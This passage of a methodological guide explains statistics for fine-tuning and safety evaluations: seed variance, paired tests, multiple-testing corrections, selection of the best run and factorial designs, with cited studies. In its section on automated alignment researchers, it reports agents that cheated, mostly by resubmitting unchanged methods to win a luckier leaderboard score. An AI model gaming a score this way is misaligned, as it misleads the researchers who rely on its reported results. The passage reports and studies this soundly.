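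Cundy acknowledges these problems. He adds that only about 2 per cent of answers were misaligned overall, that two of the questions produced most of the effect, and that some misalignment remained at high ranks, where his hypothesis predicts none. Repeating a few of the lower-rank runs in 4-bit precision would take little compute and would test whether precision matters. If misalignment at rank 48 stayed the same, the change of precision would be a much less likely explanation for the fall.

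## How much of a measured gain is chance or selection?

Even when two runs differ only in the change under study, the difference between their scores is partly due to chance. Training one configuration with two seeds produces two different models, and one model scores differently on different sets of test prompts. Its score can vary even on the same prompts, because the model samples its words at random and an LLM judge doesn't always give the same answer the same mark. Each of these errors has its own remedy, and some remedies take far more resources than others.

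### Test items, sampling and judging

If a model passes a share $p$ of $n$ independent test items, with one answer to each, the standard error of its pass rate (the typical size of the chance error) is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a model that refuses 90 per cent of harmful requests, the standard error is 7.5 points with 16 requests and 2.0 points with 218, the sizes of Manacá's small and large safety tests. The true rate usually lies within two standard errors of the measured one, so a difference of one or two requests out of 16 is weak evidence of a real change. The standard error formula also fails at the extremes. It gives an error of zero for a model that refuses all 16 requests, yet a model with a true refusal rate of 83 per cent would refuse all 16 about one time in twenty.

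This error has two parts. Each item has its own probability $p_i$ that the model passes it, and

$$p(1-p) = \text{mean of } p_i(1-p_i) \;+\; \text{variance of } p_i$$

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses "prediction noise" for the noise from randomly sampling answers and "data noise" for the noise from which items happen to be in the test. Drawing several answers per item reduces prediction noise, but only adding items reduces data noise. If a model has a 90% chance of passing each item, ten answers to each of 16 items give as precise a score as one answer to each of 160 items. If it always passes some items and always fails the others, extra answers to the same items don't make the score more precise.

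The judge adds its own variation. *SGDPO* (2025) sent the same answers to a GPT judge twice. Scores on the MT-Bench benchmark were fairly stable, but scores on AlpacaEval 2, which many preference-tuning papers rely on, varied notably more. Averaging repeated judgements reduces this variation but not bias, because a biased judge makes the same mistake every time.

### How much does the seed matter?

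Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two models, with 1 and 7 billion weights, on two harmless instruction datasets. They used five seeds per combination and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. Fine-tuning made the models more harmful in every run, but the size of the increase depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, the same configuration fulfilled 73 per cent of the requests with one seed and 82 per cent with another.

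Some of those nine points come from the random sampling of the models' words in that test. Sampling alone would give a standard deviation of at most 2 points, which would put the best and worst of five scores about 4.6 points apart on average. The seed probably accounts for much of the rest. Nine points is also the largest of about 40 such gaps, so it overstates the typical gap.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) applied the same safety SFT and DPO to 75 base models, with two seeds each, and measured how often jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, worked on the 150 resulting models. The pretraining data accounted for 49 per cent of the variance between models, the particular pretraining run for 32 per cent, and the post-training seed for 19 per cent (95 per cent interval 11 to 37). Estimating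 the average for a given set of pretraining data from one model gave a standard error of 3.44 points. Averaging three models from separate pretraining runs reduced this to 1.99.

A team that keeps one base model only has to account for variation from the post-training seed. Variation between pretraining runs, which was larger here, also matters if the team expects its recipe to work equally well on the next base model. The models had a billion weights each, and nobody has repeated the experiment at the size of a commercial model.

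Chang and colleagues collected 20 answers to each of 3,212 prompts, or about 64,000 answers per model. If those answers were independent, the formula above would give an error of 0.2 points. The actual error was 3.44 points, because more test items only measure the same model more precisely. If a lucky seed produced an unusually safe model, a longer test will confirm that it is, but the next run of the same configuration will still be worse.

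With $s$ seeds, all tested on the same $n$ items, the variance of a configuration's average score is at most

$$\frac{\sigma_{\mathrm{seed}}^2}{s} + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

where $\sigma_{\mathrm{seed}}$ is the standard deviation between seeds. The table takes this to be 3 points and the pass rate to be 90 per cent.

| Seeds | Test items | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 218 | 3.6 points |
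| 1 | 10,000 | 3.0 points |
| 5 | 218 | at most 2.4 points |
| 5 | 1,000 | at most 1.6 points |

Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, calls the underlying mistake pseudoreplication, which means counting observations as independent when they aren't. His example is reporting $n$ as a million because one run of a network simulation recorded a million packets, when the number of independent experiments is one. He advises doing at least ten runs, summarising each by a single number, and calculating errors across runs.

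Fine-tuning studies that repeat seeds often stop at three or five. With so few, the standard deviation is itself uncertain, so a 95 per cent interval has to extend 2.8 standard errors either side of the mean for five seeds and 4.3 for three, rather than the usual 2. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compared its preference method, GAPO, with SimPO on a 7-billion-weight Mistral model, using three fresh seeds for each. GAPO's lowest score was 33.89 and SimPO's highest was 33.01. That looks decisive, but if the two methods were equally good, one of them would win all such comparisons one time in ten. A test that uses only the order of the scores can't reach the 5 per cent threshold with three seeds on each side. (A t-test, which also uses the size of the gaps, might.)

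In the invented example, if scores vary across seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 4.2 points. The team's 12-point gain is too large to be seed variation, but the 2 points from adding general data alone would be too small to distinguish from it. Measuring those 2 points with a standard error of 1 point would take 18 seeds of each configuration. Attributing a gain therefore usually takes more runs than showing that it exists, because each change contributes less than the total gain.

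### Paired tests

Testing two models on the same items removes much of the item variation, because a hard item lowers both scores. Suppose the old model refuses 196 of 218 harmful requests and the new one refuses 205, a gain of 4.1 points. If the two scores came from separate sets of requests, the standard error of the difference would be 2.6 points and the p-value about 0.11. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were equally good.)

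If both models answer the same requests, the team can also count how many only the new model got right and how many only the old model got right. McNemar's test uses only these disagreements, and gives the probability that fair coin tosses would split them at least this unevenly.

| Requests the new model fixed | Requests it broke | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 11 | 0.15 |

Both rows give the same 9-request gain. In the first, the models agree on nearly everything, so a net change of nine is easier to distinguish from chance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* reports that a paired comparison can detect differences several times smaller than an unpaired one can. The test needs no extra evaluation runs if the team has kept the results for each item.

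A small p-value here means that these two *models* differ, but the difference might come only from their seeds. To compare the configurations, the team has to pair whole runs. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) did this for DPO on a task unrelated to safety, in which a model learns to describe its internal activity in words. It trained with five seeds and subtracted the SFT score from the DPO score within each seed. The average gain was 0.089, with a standard deviation of only 0.010 between seeds. Subtracting within each seed cancels any luck that the SFT and DPO models share. Giving two unrelated configurations the same seed number may not help in this way, because the number then fixes little that the runs have in common.

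### Testing many things at once

Krishnamachari points out that twenty tests of changes that do nothing will produce, on average, one "significant" result at the 5 per cent level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent. Three on-off changes have seven effects, counting interactions, and if none is real, testing all seven gives a 30 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

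Holm's method gives the same protection as the Bonferroni correction that Li used in OXRL, and is never less powerful. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method allows some false alarms but limits their expected share of the reported effects. With $m$ tests, it finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is no more than $0.05\,k/m$, and reports the effects with the $k$ smallest p-values.

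If four tests give p-values of 0.004, 0.014, 0.03 and 0.2, one effect is significant under Bonferroni, with its threshold of 0.0125, two under Holm and three under Benjamini–Hochberg. Holm suits a final claim about which change worked, and Benjamini–Hochberg suits a list of changes worth testing again. With either method, the number of tests has to include any the team ran but left out of the paper.

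### The best of twenty runs

Picking the best score is a form of multiple testing, but it's easy to overlook because it produces no p-value. If 20 equally good configurations have scores that differ only by chance, and the chance errors follow a normal distribution, the best score is expected to lie about 1.87 standard deviations above the average. With the 3.6-point error in the first row of the seed table, the best configuration would appear almost 7 points better than average, even though it is no better than the others. The expected excess is 1.16 standard deviations for five configurations and about 2.6 for 150.

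Real configurations differ, so luck explains only part of the top-scoring configuration's lead over the average. If the true differences between configurations are as large as the chance errors, luck explains about half of that lead. Because some of the lead is luck, the winner will on average score lower when it is scored again.

Whether that luck is a problem depends on what the team wants to claim. A team that releases the winning checkpoint keeps any gain from a lucky seed, since those weights really are better, but loses any gain from lucky test items or sampled answers. A claim about the *configuration* must also hold for new seeds, so the team should retrain the winner and its nearest rivals and discard the scores it used to choose them. For GAPO, the development seed scored 35.70, 1.8 points above the lowest fresh seed.

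### Reusing the same evaluation

Repeated rounds of diagnosis and retraining also select for high scores, because the team keeps a new model only if it beats the last one. Even if the changes in ten rounds all do nothing, the best-scoring of the eleven models will, on average, score about 1.6 standard deviations above its true score.

Choosing changes by diagnosing test failures fits a model to the test more closely than blind search does. Suppose the model refuses a test request about killing a computer process, and the team adds training examples about processes. The model now passes. The test request never entered the training data, but information about it did, through the team's choice of examples. The model may still refuse to explain how to shoot a portrait or blow up a photograph, because the team repaired only the failures that its test happened to contain.

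A team can avoid inflating its final score through selection by using a fresh held-out evaluation. It sets aside items of the same kind, leaves them unread while it diagnoses and tunes, and scores the final model on them once. The score isn't inflated because those items had no influence on any choice. This works only once, since the fresh test becomes another development test when the team reads the new failures and retrains. Fresh items also can't correct a biased judge or reveal a behaviour that neither test covers, as happened with sycophancy at OpenAI.

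### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a search that faced these problems at large scale. Agents built on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 looked for fine-tuning methods that reduce a given alignment failure, with five agents working on each failure in parallel. Each agent read earlier results, proposed a method, and described it in writing before seeing any score for it. A second model checked the code for forbidden steps, such as copying answers from a stronger model. Training took about 30 minutes on one GPU, a separate program scored the result, and the score went onto a shared leaderboard. Each search lasted up to 48 hours.

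The agents optimised three to five benchmarks for each failure, knowing their names and current scores but not the test questions. They never learned of a further, held-out benchmark. A method was disqualified if it clearly lowered the score on any of three capability benchmarks, which covered academic knowledge, school mathematics and exact instruction-following.

The optimised score measures how much a method closes the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. It combines the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method scores zero if even one benchmark does not improve.

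| Alignment failure | What the held-out benchmark tests | Methods tried | Gap closed by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Choices in text adventures | 44 | 96% |
| Deception | New incentives to deceive | 163 | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Hidden instructions met while using tools | 151 | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | An unseen family of attacks | 152 | 67% |
| Social bias | Stories about two people | 170 | 60% |
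| Privacy violation | Cases under European data law | 209 | 57% |
| Power seeking | Unseen games | 162 | 41% |
| Hallucination | Checking summaries | 200 | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Science questions | 188 | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Repeated pushback on a false premise | 221 | 26% |

The last column comes from the benchmarks that the agents optimised, so selection inflates it. The held-out results are better evidence. For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark, which would be very unlikely if the gains were only luck.

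Chen and colleagues then used the held-out benchmark to choose among the leading methods. It was therefore no longer an independent test, so they added Petri, an auditing tool. In Petri, one language model, the auditor, invents scenarios and talks to the model under test, and a judge scores the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The chosen methods were safer than the untrained model for almost every failure and conversation length. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. These checks make it hard to believe that the agents only fitted their benchmarks, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge.

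A method can fit the benchmark it was optimised on without working on related ones. When a team of agents optimised a single prompt-injection benchmark, its winning method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that benchmark, but it closed only 2.0 per cent on one related benchmark and widened the gap by 11.9 per cent on another. It also closed 69.4 per cent on the held-out benchmark, so a researcher with only that held-out test would have concluded that the method worked in general. On jailbreaks, three teams each optimised a different benchmark, and the average change on the benchmarks they hadn't seen was close to zero.

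Gains also shrank toward the top of the leaderboard. For deception, a method from the middle of the leaderboard had a Petri score of 5.4 and the winner had 5.7, compared with 7.5 for the untrained model (lower is safer). For prompt injection, the middle method improved the score by 6.2 points and the winner by 6.6. The researchers suggest that the benchmarks or the small models may have reached a limit, or that gains are only slowing. The same pattern would appear if the top methods were ranked partly by luck.

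Some agents exploited luck on purpose. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a better score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one case of cheating reached a top three, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. Human researchers also select for luck when they train five seeds and report the best result.

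### What the capability check could miss

The check disqualified a method only if the 95 per cent confidence intervals of the trained and untrained models didn't overlap. With 200 instruction-following prompts and a pass rate of about 70 per cent, each interval extends 6.4 points either side, so the pass rate must drop by nearly 13 points before the intervals stop overlapping. The paper reports that the check could miss drops of up to roughly 11 to 13 points.

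Instruction-following fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop passed the check, though a paired test on the same 200 prompts would probably have caught some of them. The ten results aren't fully independent, because they share test prompts and some starting models, but chance alone would rarely push all ten in the same direction. The paper's abstract describes the methods as "preserving general capability", while the web version by Chen and colleagues says "largely preserving", which is more accurate.

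### The comparison with human researchers

Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours for each method. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. That average includes failures where every human method scored zero, so the agents had very little to beat. On the four failures where a human method passed the capability check and scored above zero, the agents took 8.6 hours on average.

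The researchers never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents could learn from every earlier result. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison, and they concede that the maximum of roughly 150 noisy scores is "biased upwards". More tries would favour the agents even without noise, as with unequal tuning budgets. If the two groups' ideas were equally good on average and equally varied, the best of 150 would beat the best of six by about 1.4 standard deviations. Trying 150 ideas helps when the aim is to find a working method, but it isn't evidence that the agents have better ideas.

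In a second, fairer test of human ideas, the agents started from a researcher's proposal in 30 searches and chose their own direction in another 30. Both groups did about equally well, which suggests that a human starting point makes little difference when the agents are free to abandon it.

The deception result shows why a higher score doesn't identify which change caused it. The best human idea and the best agent method both relied mainly on training the model to give its own honest answer even under pressure. The agent's version added matched pairs of true and false premises, but it also used half the learning rate, half the LoRA rank, one pass through the data instead of two, and about twice as many examples. The researcher had described the settings as starting values but had no chance to tune them. The gap between the two scores could come from the matched pairs, from any of the settings,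 or from the number of attempts.

### Does the study credit parts of the winning methods?

The only direct evidence about parts comes from experiments on sycophancy. Chen and colleagues repeated the search under three sets of restrictions, with at least 150 methods in each.

| What the agents could use | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|
| SFT on public data, unaltered | 6.0% |
| SFT on any permitted data | 4.5% |
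| The same, plus a KL term tying the model to a frozen copy of itself | 18.7% |
| Any method | 26.4% |

They conclude that the training objective matters more than the data. The jump from 4.5 to 18.7 per cent supports this for one failure in one small model, and they call it a case study. But each result comes from a single search. In a separate experiment, they removed parts of the agents' working environment, such as the forum where agents share findings, and the results ranged from 17.1 to 29.4 per cent. They report that results varied more between repeats of the same condition than between conditions. If the restricted searches vary as much, the difference between 18.7 and 26.4 per cent could easily be chance, and even the jump from 4.5 to 18.7 needs to be repeated.

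These searches also show how far the agents get when an ingredient is forbidden but they can replace it with something else, whereas an ablation would show what the ingredient contributes to the winning method. The winning method in the unrestricted sycophancy search trained the model to imitate a copy of itself with its internal activity pushed away from sycophancy. The paper attributes most of the gain to the imitation and the rest to the push. Retraining with that method but without the push, at the same settings and with several seeds, would measure what the push adds.

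## Which runs should be made to separate the effects of several changes?

To learn what each change contributed, a team has to train some of the configurations that its combined retrain skipped. The configurations it chooses determine which effects it can estimate and how precisely. In the invented example, all eight scores are known: 60 for the baseline, 66 with the lower learning rate (A), 63 with the larger beta (B), 62 with the added general data (C), 62 with A and B, 76 with A and C, 65 with B and C, and 72 with all three.

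### One change at a time

In the most familiar plan, the team trains the baseline and one model for each change. This takes four runs and gives gains of 6, 3 and 2 points, which are correct if the team will make only one of the changes. But the team never trains a model with both A and C, so it doesn't see that combination's score of 76. *From Screening to Optimization*, a guide to planning experiments in nanoparticle formulation, gives the standard objection that changing one factor at a time misses both interactions and the true optimum.

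The objection applies less strongly to a team that keeps each improvement before testing the next change. This approach also takes four runs, and the result depends on the order in which the team tests the changes.

| Order of testing | Changes kept | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A and C | 76 |
| A, C, B | A and C | 76 |
| C, A, B | A and C | 76 |
| B, C, A | A, B and C | 72 |
| C, B, A | A, B and C | 72 |
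| B, A, C | B and C | 65 |

Half of the orders find the best configuration, including both that begin with A, so starting with the most promising change is sensible. But every decision depends on a single pair of runs. If repeated runs of one configuration vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, a team that starts with C will measure no gain about one time in four, even though C adds 2 points, and will drop the change.

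### All eight combinations

A *factorial design* varies several settings together in a balanced way. The full version includes every combination, so three on-off changes require eight runs. To find the main effect of A, the team subtracts the average score of the four models without A (62.5) from the average of the four with it (69).

| Effect | One change at a time | All eight combinations |
|---|---|---|
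| A | +6 | +6.5 |
| B | +3 | −0.5 |
| C | +2 | +6.0 |
| A with B | not measured | −3.5 |
| A with C | not measured | +4 |
| B with C | not measured | 0 |

(The interactions here are halved, as in many textbooks, so −3.5 is the −7 of the earlier calculation.)

The full factorial is also more precise for the same number of runs, because every run contributes to every effect. Suppose again that runs vary by 2 points. A main effect is the difference between two averages of four runs. If the team instead spent its eight runs on two seeds each of the baseline, A, B and C, each effect would be a difference between two averages of two:

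$$\sqrt{\frac{2^2}{4}+\frac{2^2}{4}} = 1.41 \qquad\text{against}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{2^2}{2}+\frac{2^2}{2}} = 2.0$$

Reaching 1.41 with one change at a time would take 16 runs. Factorial designs save more runs as the number of changes grows, which is why medical researchers use them. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* describes a trial that needed 632 participants to test seven components of a therapy for depression. Testing each component in a separate trial of that size would take over 4,400 participants.

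That precision applies to average effects. The difference that B makes to the effect of A is −7 points, with a standard error of 2.8, and reducing that error to 1.41 would take 32 runs. *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* recommends stating in advance whether a trial is meant to test several treatments efficiently or to find out whether they interact, since a trial can rarely do both well. *When should factorial designs be used for late-phase randomised controlled trials?* makes this efficiency conditional on there being no substantial interaction. For example, a team that read only B's main effect, which is close to zero, would miss the reversal and conclude that beta hardly matters.

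*Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) used a small factorial design to find out which part of a fine-tuning recipe had improved a small model's use of tools. The study crossed the diversity of the training corpus with two learning rates, 0.00001 and 0.000002. A fifth run repeated one configuration with a different seed. The two models with the same configuration differed by 2.4 points in choosing and using tools correctly, a gap as large as the effect of the learning rate within the diverse corpus. Without that run, the researchers could easily have mistaken chance variation for an effect of the learning rate. Their other measure, how much of its training text a model could recite, could not separate the effects because every model recited nearly all of it.

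### Half of the combinations

Six changes can be combined in 64 ways, and few teams can train them all. In a *fractional* factorial design, the team trains a balanced selection of the combinations. For the three changes in the example, one such selection is A alone, B alone, C alone and all three together. Each change is on in two runs and off in two, so the team can compare averages as before.

| Run | Score | A | B | C | A × C |
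|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66 | + | − | − | − |
| B | 63 | − | + | − | + |
| C | 62 | − | − | + | − |
| A, B and C | 72 | + | + | + | + |

This plan gives 6.5 for A, which is right, but 3.5 for B and 2.5 for C, where the true averages are −0.5 and 6.0. The last column shows what went wrong. It multiplies the signs of A and C, so it is the column a statistician would use to calculate their interaction, and it is identical to the column for B. The four scores therefore can't distinguish a benefit from B from an interaction between A and C. Statisticians call this *aliasing*. What the plan measures is really

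$$A + BC = 6.5 + 0, \qquad B + AC = -0.5 + 4, \qquad C + AB = 6 - 3.5$$

A team using it would credit the larger beta with 3.5 points that it does not add on average, and would underrate the general data. Running more seeds would only estimate the wrong quantity more precisely.

Training the other four configurations (the baseline, AB, AC and BC) resolves the ambiguity. Alone, they give estimates of 6.5, −4.5 and 9.5 for the effects of A, B and C. These differ from the first half's estimates because the interactions enter with the opposite sign. The two estimates for B, 3.5 and −4.5, average to −0.5, its true main effect, and half their difference is 4, the interaction of A with C. A team can therefore start with one half of the configurations and decide afterwards whether it needs the other.

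### Resolution

A fractional plan's *resolution* describes what kinds of effects it mixes together. In the half plan, multiplying the signs of A, B and C gives + in every row. The resolution is the number of letters in the shortest product that is the same in every row, which here is three, written as the Roman numeral III. The table follows *Fractional factorial design specifications and design resolution*, part of a handbook from NIST, the US standards institute.

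| Resolution | What the plan mixes together | 4 runs | 8 runs | 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| III | Main effects with two-way interactions | 3 changes | 5 to 7 | 9 to 15 |
| IV | Two-way interactions with one another | – | 4 | 6 to 8 |
| V | Two-way interactions with three-way ones | – | – | 5 |
| All combinations | Nothing | 2 | 3 | 4 |

NIST recommends resolution III designs, and sometimes resolution IV, for screening, which means picking the few changes that matter from a long list. These designs work if interactions are much smaller than main effects, or if the team will check the selected changes before acting on the result. The half plan above meets neither condition. A team that knew something about DPO would also have had reason to expect both interactions that spoiled its results.

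In a resolution IV design, some interactions share an estimate, so the team has to judge which one is responsible. Suppose the team adds a fourth change, D, a new system prompt in the training examples, and uses such a design to train eight of the 16 combinations. The interaction of learning rate with data then has the same estimate as the interaction of beta with the system prompt. If that estimate is large, the interaction of learning rate with data is a much more plausible explanation, though the runs don't prove it. It helps to assign the letters so that each interaction the team expects shares its estimate with one it doesn't expect.

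Follow-up runs can also focus on a single setting. NIST gives an example in which seven changes are tested in eight runs, which are then repeated with the signs reversed for only one change. Together, the 16 runs separate that change's main effect and each of its six two-way interactions from all other main effects and two-way interactions. The other six main effects remain mixed with interactions. In fine-tuning, the learning rate is the obvious choice because so many other settings depend on it.

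### A replicated factorial study

Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, used a resolution V plan with language models and repeated every run. The study concerns pretraining, so its numbers say little about alignment, but it is a rare chance to see whether published improvements add up. The baseline is a small model with 51 million weights. Sengupta, who works at JPMorgan Chase, tested five changes to it:

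- G adds a gate, a learned filter, to the output of each attention layer, and narrows other layers to pay for it.
- M replaces the optimiser AdamW with Muon for most of the weights.
- S adds extra normalisation, which keeps the size of internal signals steady.
- E adds mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token to a few of many small subnetworks.
- H replaces six of the eight attention layers with Gated DeltaNet, a form of running memory.

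Five changes, each on or off, give 32 combinations. Sengupta trained the 16 that have an odd number of changes on, with two seeds each and about 300 million tokens per run. Models with the same seed saw identical batches of text. The outcome was the average next-token prediction loss on unseen text, measured in nats (natural-log units), where lower is better.

| Effect | Aliased with | Seed 0 | Seed 1 |
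|---|---|---|---|
| E | GMSH | −0.0964 | −0.1001 |
| M | GSEH | −0.0486 | −0.0526 |
| H | GMSE | −0.0369 | −0.0361 |
| S | GMEH | −0.0190 | −0.0198 |
| G | MSEH | +0.0021 | +0.0015 |
| M with H | GSE | +0.0106 | +0.0139 |
| G with M | SEH | +0.0108 | +0.0124 |
| S with E | GMH | −0.0124 | −0.0099 |
| M with E | GSH | −0.0094 | −0.0090 |
| G with E | MSH | −0.0073 | −0.0063 |
| G with S | MEH | −0.0063 | −0.0041 |

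The four remaining interactions were within the margin of ±0.0043 nats that Sengupta allows for chance in a two-seed average. The correlation between the two seeds' estimates is 0.996 across all 15 effects and 0.94 across the interactions alone. With both seeds, the model with all five changes had the lowest loss of the 16.

Sengupta concludes that the gains mostly add up, with small interactions that repeat. The interactions are small compared with the effect of the experts, which is by far the largest, but they matter to a builder deciding whether to add the Gated DeltaNet hybrid or the extra normalisation. Taken at face value, they mean that the hybrid lowers the loss by 0.049 nats with AdamW but by 0.024 with Muon, about half as much. The extra normalisation lowers the loss by 0.031 nats with experts and by 0.008 without them.

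The repeats also corrected the estimate of the noise. With a single seed, estimating an average and 15 effects uses all 16 scores, leaving none to measure the noise. Sengupta first used Lenth's method, which infers the noise from the spread of the effects by assuming that most of them are close to zero. This gave a run-to-run variation of about 0.020 nats, while the repeated runs gave 0.0036. The first estimate was too high because most of the effects were real and Lenth's method counted them as noise, so only E, M and H stood out at first.

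The result for the gate is harder to accept. Added to the plain baseline, which isn't one of the 16 configurations, the gate lowered the loss by 0.019 nats with seed 0. Averaged over the 16, it did nothing. Two-way interactions could in principle explain the difference, but a calculation from the table and the one small interaction left out of it (G with H, +0.0042) shows that they don't. If only main effects and two-way interactions mattered, the gate alone should have changed the seed-0 loss by

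$$0.0021 - (-0.0073 - 0.0063 + 0.0042 + 0.0108) = +0.0007$$

The measured figure differs from this by about 0.02 nats, more than five times the run-to-run variation. Either the single baseline run was unusually poor, or the three-way and higher interactions are not negligible when added together. The second possibility matters because the "M with H" estimate can be attributed to that interaction, rather than to its alias GSE, only if the higher-order interactions are small. Running the baseline with a few more seeds would help decide between the two explanations.

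Sengupta notes that E tests extra capacity as well as routing. The expert models have about 161 million weights in total, three times as many as the baseline, although they use a similar number for each token. He also found a bug that let the model see the next token at one layer width, which produced an impossibly low loss. Tests on narrower models had missed it. In a factorial design, a bug that lowers the loss only when one switch is on looks exactly like a benefit from that switch.

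Fine-tuning teams shouldn't expect such clean results. The largest effect here is 27 times the run-to-run variation, compared with six times for the 12-point gain in the invented example. If safety scores vary by 3 points between seeds, a 32-run plan like Sengupta's would give each effect a standard error of about 1.1 points.

### Settings that depend on each other

In fine-tuning, the best value of one setting often depends on another, so a factorial design can end up comparing good configurations with very poor ones. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about 33 times the best rate for training all the weights. Their main sweep covered nine Qwen and Llama models and four datasets from customers of their employer, Baseten. If a team crossed LoRA and full training with learning rates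 of 0.001 and 0.00003, each training method would get one good rate and one bad one. The interaction would be very large, and neither main effect would mean much.

The team can solve this by defining the levels relative to each method. It could compare LoRA at 0.001 and 0.0003 with full training at 0.00003 and 0.00001, so that the second factor becomes "the best rate or about a third of it". Sengupta similarly chose a peak rate for each optimiser in preliminary sweeps, 0.002 for AdamW and 0.016 for Muon, before he started the factorial. The measured effect is then that of the optimiser together with its learning rate, and the count of runs should include those sweeps.

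*Learning Rate Matters* (2026) agrees with the Muon study described earlier that the best learning rate generally falls as the LoRA rank rises, and recommends retuning it after every change of rank. It also suggests keeping the batch size fixed if compute is limited. O'Neill and colleagues tested combinations of learning rate and batch size and found that the best learning rate barely changed with batch size, which supports that advice.

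In O'Neill and colleagues' experiments on Qwen3 8B, the better learning rate schedule depended on the learning rate. At a rate of 0.0001, a constant schedule beat cosine decay in all six comparisons, by 0.018 nats on average. At 0.001, their recommended rate for LoRA, cosine decay did better in all six, by 0.045 nats. A team that tested schedules first, while its learning rate was too low, would choose the constant schedule, which would become the worse choice once the team corrected the rate.

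### Runs that fail

O'Neill and colleagues planned 1,008 configurations for this sweep and analyzed the 970 that ended with a lower validation loss than the untrained model. All 38 excluded runs used LoRA at the highest learning rate, 0.003. Sixteen of them were Llama 3.1 8B runs, covering every combination of dataset and batch size at that rate. Averaging only the remaining runs would therefore make that rate look better than it is, because the models it suits worst have been excluded.

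Losing a run also damages the plan. Stat-Ease's *Randomized Factorial Designs*, the documentation for an experiment-planning program, warns that in its smallest resolution IV plans, one missing result reduces the resolution to III. The program adds two spare runs by default. A missing run does less damage to a full factorial. If the AC run in the invented example crashed, the team could assume that there is no three-way interaction and solve for the missing score, which comes out at exactly 76. But if a run diverged because of its settings, there is no good score to recover, and filling one in would lead the team to recommend a configuration that doesn't train.

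If a run fails, repeating it with a second seed can show whether the failure was bad luck. It also helps to train the riskiest combination first, such as the highest learning rate with the most epochs. If that run diverges, the team can choose milder values before starting the other runs.

### More than two values

On-off plans test only two values of each setting, but the best learning rate, beta or share of general data usually lies in the middle of a range. If the best rate is 0.001 and a team tests 0.0003 and 0.003, both could score about the same, and the learning rate would appear not to matter.

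Testing three values of each of three settings takes 27 runs. NIST suggests a check that needs fewer runs: add one configuration with every setting halfway between its two values. In the invented example, if the scores changed in a straight line with each setting, this centre point would score 65.75, the average of the other eight configurations. A score of 74 would indicate a peak somewhere inside the range, but not which setting causes it. For learning rates, the halfway point should be taken on a logarithmic scale. Training the centre point several times also gives an estimate of the noise.

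Some factors have several unordered values, such as a choice between four datasets. Testing every combination of four datasets and two on-off changes takes sixteen runs.

### From small models to large ones

Developers often save compute by running the plan on a smaller model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using small models and short runs to choose data for midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. Each test mixed one new source, at 50 per cent, with the mixture from the previous large run. This shared background makes the sources comparable. But testing one new source at a time can't show how two new sources affect each other, and a small source may behave differently at half of the data than at its final share.

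The evidence on whether results carry over between model sizes is mixed. O'Neill and colleagues found that a LoRA learning rate of 0.001 was close to the best for models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and that it worked without further tuning on models with 80 and 235 billion. In the DPO study described earlier, Mahadik and colleagues found that the ranking of configurations reversed between small and large models. Both may be right, since the first study used SFT and chose settings by validation loss, while the second used DPO and ranked models on chat benchmarks. O'Neill and colleagues report that validation loss tracks judged quality within one recipe on one model, but not between model families. The DPO study is more relevant to preference training, where rankings from small models may therefore not hold for large ones.

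*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) tested each combination of training stage and training method (LoRA or full training) on GPT-2, and concluded that DPO added only marginal gains to strong SFT. The study limits this conclusion to small models and modest data, and planning an alignment project for a modern model around it would be risky.

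Model size is best treated as another factor, which may interact with the others. A team could run eight combinations on the small model, then repeat on the large one only the four that cross its two most important changes. If the effects have the same sign and roughly the same size on both models, the other small-model results become more believable.

### A thousand fine-tuned models

Large grids of runs show how much a dataset's effect depends on the model. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) produced 1,070 SFT models. They started with 12 base models of about 7 billion parameters, developed mainly for English, Chinese or Japanese, and trained each on 1,000 examples from each of ten datasets and on a mixture of all ten. Using both LoRA and full training gave 264 combinations. For three of the base models, they also compared 1,000 with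 20,000 examples and followed training for ten epochs, so many of the 1,070 models are probably successive checkpoints of the same run. They searched for good LoRA and full-training settings beforehand, prepared all the data in the same way and tested on 12 benchmarks. They excluded two base models because the evaluation conditions were inconsistent.

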